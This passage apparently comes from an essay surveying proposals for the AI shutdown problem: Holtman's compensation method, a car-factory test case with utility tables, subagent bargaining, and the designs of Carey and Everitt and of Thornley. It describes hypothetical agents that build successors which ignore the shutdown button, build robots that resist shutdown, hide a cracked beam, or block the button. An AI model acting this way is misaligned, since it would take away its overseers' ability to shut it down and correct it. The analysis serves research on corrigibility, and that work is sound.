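Another commenter argued that Koen Holtman had already solved the shutdown problem in his 2019 paper *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. Holtman extends the compensation method to an agent that runs for many steps and adds further correction terms. The commenter thought these corrections would also work in the setting of the 2024 proposal, although it was not obvious how to apply them to subagents.

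A co-author of the proposal spent about an hour on the paper and concluded that the method basically doesn't work. Before the button is pressed, the compensation cancels everything to do with u2, so the agent acts as if it will maximise u1 forever and has no reason to make its successors stoppable. The paper claims to prove that another incentive prevents this. The co-author expected to find an error in the proof but had not found one.

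According to the commenter, the basic version of Holtman's agent is indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable successors, while the version with a further correction term builds stoppable ones. The paper includes a simulation in which the agent can build a successor that resists shutdown but does not do so. The commenter pointed out that anyone who thinks the method fails must also think that the simulation has a bug or misrepresents the problem, and offered to program any test case a sceptic could describe.

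The sceptic proposed a scenario based on Holtman's cars. The agent starts by building one of two machines and has no choices after that. One machine makes a petrol car at every step forever. The other makes petrol cars until someone presses the button, then switches to electric ones. The sceptic predicted that the basic agent would actively prefer the machine that ignores the button and, with less confidence, expected the corrected agent to do the same.

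A small calculation may explain why they disagreed about the basic agent. Let u1 count petrol cars and u2 count electric cars made after a press. The machines run for ten steps, and there is an even chance that someone presses the button halfway through. After a press, the bonus is supposed to replace the electric cars in the agent's score with the petrol cars it could otherwise have expected. For a machine that switches, that means five more petrol cars if the bonus is calculated as though the button had stayed unpressed, but none if it is calculated given the press, because the machine would have switched anyway.

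| Machine | Bonus assumes no press | Bonus takes the press as given | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Switches to electric cars | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 5 |

The agent is indifferent on the first reading, as the commenter claimed, but prefers the machine that ignores the button on the second, as the sceptic claimed. The calculation doesn't settle which reading fits Holtman's definitions, and it leaves out his further correction term. Even on the first reading, which favours Holtman, the basic agent would build the machine that ignores the button if adding the switching mechanism meant making just one fewer petrol car.

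Both subagents would accept the switching machine, and an efficient agreement would choose it, because it is better for subagent 2 and no worse for subagent 1. If choosing it meant one fewer petrol car, they would have to bargain. The veto would not help, because building nothing also produces no electric cars, so subagent 2 would tolerate the machine that ignores the button. Nash's rule would still pick the switching machine, since its product is 9 × 5 = 45, compared with 10 × 0 = 0 for the machine that ignores the button.

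The two also disagreed about what counts as progress. The sceptic complained that Holtman adds a new patch for each failure, and that the many steps and recursive definitions make mistakes harder to notice. Holtman's model also assumes that the agent can observe everything at every step, which is unrealistic. The commenter conceded that some of the patches were unsatisfying, particularly those that add a constant. The constant would have to be unlimited, for example, if an outsider could bribe the agent with unlimited utility. Even so, the commenter considered Holtman's proofs and simulation a clear advance on the 2015 paper, and thought it wasteful to start the field over without them.

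The sceptic's argument is sound against the plain compensation method, as the table of child agents at the start of this section confirms. The argument remains a prediction about Holtman's corrected agent, and the simulation is some evidence against it. Success in one toy world can't establish that the corrections always work, but the car factory is still a useful test because it is simple enough to reveal a clear failure, and a single one would disprove the claim.

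### One agent instead of two

Since a single agent can maximise any weighted sum, designers might not need subagents at all. The earlier suggestion of a single agent whose plans must beat the default under both utilities left open what it should maximise among the plans that pass, and this choice turns out to matter. Suppose the default is worth 0 under both utilities and the agent may use lotteries:

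| What the agent maximises among plans that pass | Chance of an unstoppable child agent, original site | Chance on the larger site |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 |
| V1 + V2 | 0 | 1 in 11 |
| V1 × V2 | 0 | 0 |

The product in the last row is the Nash product, so the agent reaches the bargain that two equally powerful subagents would have reached, without the risk of threats. For a fixed list of plans, this seems better than actual negotiation in almost every respect.

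The single agent would still need something like a binding contract with itself. The two plans discussed earlier were acceptable only as a coin toss, so if the coin selects the plan worth −5 under u2, an agent that repeats the test will reject it. The same problem arises after the agent has looked at the button. If it kept applying both tests, it would never fully pursue either utility, so its designers must tell it to choose a whole plan in advance and keep to it. With many possible press times, the agent must also pass a test for each one, and these tests can block useful work just as vetoes can.

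Carey and Everitt also propose a single agent that must pass tests, but their tests concern people as well as the machine. The agent maximises a task utility among the policies that meet their three-part standard, if any exist, so it does not need the assumption about vigilance that causal indifference needs. The standard would rule out hiding a cracked beam if doing so would keep people from asking for a necessary shutdown. However, vigilance and safety depend on what people value. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could write those values down exactly could have the agent maximise them instead. They hope rougher substitutes, such as rewarding actions with small or reversible effects, will come close enough.

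Thornley also uses a single agent, but gives it incomplete preferences instead of a test. In the 2025 version of his proposal, the agent's life ends when it receives a shutdown signal, and it has preferences only between possible lives of the same length. With some further conditions, he proves that the agent will add up its expected utility given each possible length and ignore how likely each length is. The result resembles the many-subagent design with λ spread over the press times, and the agent can make long-term investments because it can choose a plan that does worse given some press times. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* asks whether the preferences such an agent reveals in its behaviour are immune to trammelling. Thornley now defines preference by behaviour, so that lacking a preference means choosing at random, and he and his co-authors report that they trained simple agents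 to do this. But his agent conditions on the time of shutdown and does not intervene on it, so it can still manage the news. In one of his examples, it builds a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only if a coin lands the right way, which raises its expected utility given a late shutdown from 2.5 to about 3.3. He expects the agent to avoid most such arrangements because of the resources they require. Like the two subagents, his agent might also block the button by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of it, and he recommends giving people several separate ways to shut it down.
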